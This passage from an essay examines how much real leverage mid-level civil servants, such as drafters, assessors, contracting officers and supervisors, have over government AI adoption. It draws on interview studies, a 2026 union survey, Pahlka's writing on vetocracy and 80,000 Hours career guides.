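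The assessor would gain more leverage from the power to decide than from being irreplaceable. If no replacement would have found the same faults, the assessor's leverage would rise only to 270, still below the drafter's. If superiors always accepted the assessor's recommendations, it would rise to 378, slightly more than the drafter's.

The formula also assumes that both officials improve things, but a position with wide reach spreads mistakes as well as good ideas. If the drafter's sentence had a 30% chance of making every system a point worse instead of a point better, the average improvement would fall to 0.4 points and the drafter's leverage would fall to 144.

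The drafter's and assessor's jobs also depend on each other. An average improvement of one point could mean that one agency in fifty uses the right to test and improves its system by 50 points. If no agency employs an assessor who can run the tests, the drafter's clause improves nothing. An organisation that already has good contract terms may therefore gain more from hiring an assessor than from hiring another drafter.

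### What officials say about their own influence

Officials in such posts give very different accounts of how much they can change. *How Policy is Really Made* (Page, 2006) draws on three sets of interviews, mostly with UK officials between Higher Executive Officer and Grade 7. One official had never worked on regulations when a superior told him to write some for a major government agency. He got help from a departmental lawyer, people who had written regulations before, and a colleague's uncle, who was a member of parliament.

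Small choices in this kind of work can decide what a law does. Page's example is a law on dangerous dogs, which may be powerful or almost useless depending on how officials define a dangerous dog. When officials asked a minister for a "steer", they might offer alternatives, and most interviewees mentioned that some of these could be straw men.

The officials had been in their jobs for an average of 17 months when Page interviewed them, and nearly half for a year or less. Several people may therefore work on one long project in turn, which limits what any of them can achieve. But an official who stays for four years may be the only person left who knows why a rule takes the form it does.

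Officials of similar rank may have less discretion in other countries. In Sweden, Page found that the state secretary, a political appointee, met even fairly junior officials every week, so they didn't have to guess what their leaders wanted. Page had only just begun comparing countries, so this is an early impression, but it suggests that British and Swedish drafters might answer quite differently if asked whether they decide or advise.

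For *Civil Unrest* (2023), Gandon interviewed 50 current and former UK officials, 74% of them at Grade 6 or 7. Unprompted, 71% spoke of wanting to serve the country or of pride in making a difference, and 29% contrasted that ambition with the reality of the job. One official valued having "the access and the power and the ability to make decisions", while another came to feel like "an insignificant drop in the sea".

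Gandon makes clear that the sample isn't representative. The volunteers came disproportionately from her own network, 46% had left the civil service, and she herself had resigned in 2022 after burning out. Former officials may remember the frustrations best. Officials' feelings about their influence, good or bad, are also weak evidence of leverage, because they rarely find out what someone else would have done in their place.

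The largest recent survey, *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026), is more directly about AI. It covers 2,067 members of the FDA, a British union for public service managers and professionals. Only 29% said that anyone had consulted them about AI at work, while 66% wanted to be more involved in how their department adopts it. When asked what would make them more likely to introduce AI in their teams, 71% chose clearer rules and guidance, and 61% chose support from a specialist central team. This supports giving a high rating to people who write guidance, though people are often wrong about what would change their behaviour.

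The Fabian Society, a think tank on the British left, published the study. The union supported it, and one of the two authors had been an intern there, though the society describes the project as editorially independent. A union has an interest in showing that ministers should consult its members. The respondents were also unusually senior. Among those whose grade is known, 65% were at Grade 6 or 7 and 12% were in the Senior Civil Service, compared with 16.2% and 1.5% of the whole civil service in 2025, according to Civil Service World. If managers this senior feel left out, officials below them have probably had less say.

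### The power to block and the power to start

Much of the frustration comes from how much easier it is to stop a project than to start one. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) gives the US law on information security as an example. The law offers about 300 security controls, and technical teams are supposed to choose the relevant ones. Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, writes that teams routinely have to implement all 300. This can add months or years to a project and leave less time for testing.

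Most of the people who must approve the system don't know which controls matter, and they risk blame only if they accept a shorter list of controls. Any one of them can restore the long list by refusing the shorter one. Pahlka calls this a "vetocracy".

Even so, a veto gives its holder less leverage than it seems to. Suppose six officials must approve a system, and five of them each have an independent 80% chance of saying yes. The sixth official's decision matters only if all five say yes, since the project fails otherwise. That happens about 33% of the time. If each of the five has a 99% chance of saying yes, the sixth official's decision matters about 95% of the time. A strict security official therefore has the most leverage in an agency where everyone else is lenient.

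Officials can also block work by mistake. Pahlka describes a policymaker who, after hearing that AI was risky, told researchers that certain programmes submitting health data could not use "algorithms". Taken literally, that would have ruled out basic data analysis. The agency eventually sorted it out, but one official's misunderstanding had disrupted the work of people who weren't necessarily using AI.

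Starting something depends more on persistence and on other people's help. In the FDA survey, 27% of respondents had tried to introduce AI to improve how their team worked, and 18% had seen others adopt it. So about two-thirds of those who tried had some success, though many of these projects were probably small. Larger ones can stall even with senior support. One respondent told Otto and Donaghy about an innovation project that had a director general's backing but couldn't get "past the first hurdle".

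In *AI in government*, Lewis (2026) argues that the main barrier to breakthroughs with AI is the structure and habits of government, including excessive risk management and rigid hierarchies. The survey suggests that more ordinary problems matter at least as much. Among respondents who had not used AI to improve their team's work, 36% cited technical skills as an obstacle and 33% cited a lack of the right technology, while only 25% cited difficult processes or legal or technical barriers. That last figure may be too low, because people who never start a project may not find out which approvals would have stopped it.

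Contracting officers look powerful because their signature commits the government, but they are the clearest example of a post with less power than it appears to have. *Culture eats policy* (Pahlka, 2023) describes a delayed GPS satellite project at the defence company Raytheon. The contract required engineers to send data through a complicated piece of software called an enterprise service bus, although they knew this was a bad idea and a simple standard method would have worked better.

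The contracting officers included the software requirement because an Air Force policy document called for it. That document followed one from the Department of Defense, which followed a 434-page federal guide from 1999. The guide mentioned the software five times, always in charts or diagrams, and never made it compulsory. Officials at each level treated it as a little more binding, and by the time it reached the contract, dozens of people would have had to agree to remove it.

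Whoever put the software in those diagrams had a large effect on a satellite project, probably without intending it. The contracting officers had the legal authority but little practical freedom. Such officers have real leverage only over matters the rules leave open.

Agency lawyers can also have less leverage than they appear to. Leaders may need their approval for some documents, but the Robodebt lawyers gave correct advice that never reached the Cabinet proposal. Lawyers have much more leverage if they review the final version as well as giving initial advice.

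### What career advisers recommend

*AI policy in the US government*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, makes a strong case for working on implementation. It argues that getting the details right, drafting sound language and dealing with other agencies are often harder than coming up with good ideas. It also argues that even fairly junior staff can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to experts.

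But the same guide rates political appointees above civil servants for impact, because appointees set direction. It generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step, since reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. It is more favourable to civil service jobs for people who already have relevant experience or seniority. This is reasonable advice for someone starting a career, but it doesn't mean an experienced analyst at OMB should leave.

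80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* distinguishes formal powers, such as issuing regulations, from informal ones, such as coordinating agencies or setting an agenda. It includes OMB in its guess at the five most promising White House offices for AI policy. It also warns that White House staff see little of how agencies carry out their policies. The White House has about 2,000 staff to oversee an executive branch of around three million people. A drafter there may therefore have very wide influence but learn late, or never, that a definition isn't working.

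80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* (2026) advises people to build expertise and contacts before a "policy window" opens, because a lot of change happens in short periods when an issue gets attention. GSA's clause, for example, went from first public draft to final text in less than seven months, so an acquisition specialist who joined in November 2026 had missed the best chance to influence it. Formal rulemaking may provide another chance.

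80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs*, an older guide to the UK, is based largely on conversations with eight civil servants. One of them, at the Treasury, determined how £250 million was spent by persuading senior officials while ministers had time to examine only larger sums. Her leverage was much smaller than £250 million, though, because a colleague would also have spent the money on something useful. The guide's rough guess is that a talented official could improve how well a budget is spent by 1% to 10%, which would make her contribution worth between £2.5 million and £25 million.

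The guide advises readers to look for overworked teams and for subjects that a minister cares about enough to act on but not enough to micromanage. It also stresses the need to do better than whoever would otherwise have taken the job. But many of the civil servants 80,000 Hours spoke to didn't feel very influential. The guide attributes this partly to jobs that offer few opportunities and partly to how hard it is to see one's own effect.

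Technical expertise is an advantage in US federal agencies, according to the American advice, but according to the British guide, analysts such as statisticians often lack influence because generalists decide the main parts of a policy. The two systems may really differ, but the British guide's age may also explain the disagreement, since officials now have to judge AI products that few generalists can test.

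80,000 Hours focuses mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so it gives a lot of weight to offices that work on chip exports or testing powerful models. Someone who wants fairer decisions about benefits might sensibly choose a welfare agency that its guides don't recommend. 80,000 Hours also wants to encourage people to take high-impact jobs, and success stories from people who stayed in government can make those jobs look more influential than they usually are. Its US guide provides a useful corrective by pointing out that officials can do damage by accident, and that a harmful government policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report.

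### The case for leaders and the front line

The best argument for aiming for a more senior post is that leaders decide whether a programme exists. They can choose the staff, change the deadline and overrule a careful drafter. One respondent in the FDA survey credited a successful reform to an ambitious director general and to "a mild but stubborn and highly principled Grade 5 doing the detailed work". In the UK, a Grade 5 is a deputy director in the Senior Civil Service, so someone above mid-level did even the detailed work.

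Some political scientists also think lower-level officials play only a small role. Page describes John Kingdon's influential theory of policy windows, in which senior politicians and activists seize opportunities to change policy and lower-level officials largely implement the result. Page objects that ministers often commit to a law before anyone has settled what it will cover, which leaves officials to decide much of its scope. Both views can be right about the same policy, since a president may decide that agencies should use more AI and an analyst may then decide which uses need safeguards.

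Leaders' leverage also depends on whether a replacement would have acted differently. A minister who carries out a manifesto promise has great authority but perhaps little leverage, because any colleague in the job would have done the same. Leaders have the most leverage when a decision is personal or unexpected, as with the order to stop using Anthropic's products.

Front-line positions arguably have leverage because safeguards depend on what staff do with an AI system's output. For example, if a supervisor raises the target for staff reviewing job applications with AI summaries from 48 to 240 per eight-hour day, the time for each application falls from ten minutes to two. Under OPM's reading of the principal-basis test, that change alone could make the system high-impact.

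Frontline teams can also reverse decisions made above them. Some tools that managers introduced in a hurry didn't last, and one respondent gave Otto and Donaghy examples of "going back to a human approach". A central drafter might still count these tools as successes long after staff stopped using them.

Each supervisor reaches only one office, but a few hundred of them together may affect more decisions than any memorandum. An individual supervisor's leverage depends on who sets the target for how fast staff work. If supervisors set their own targets, two offices with the same software could treat applicants quite differently. If headquarters sets one target for every office, a replacement supervisor would have to enforce the same pace, so most of the leverage belongs to whoever chose the target, quite possibly a mid-level analyst.
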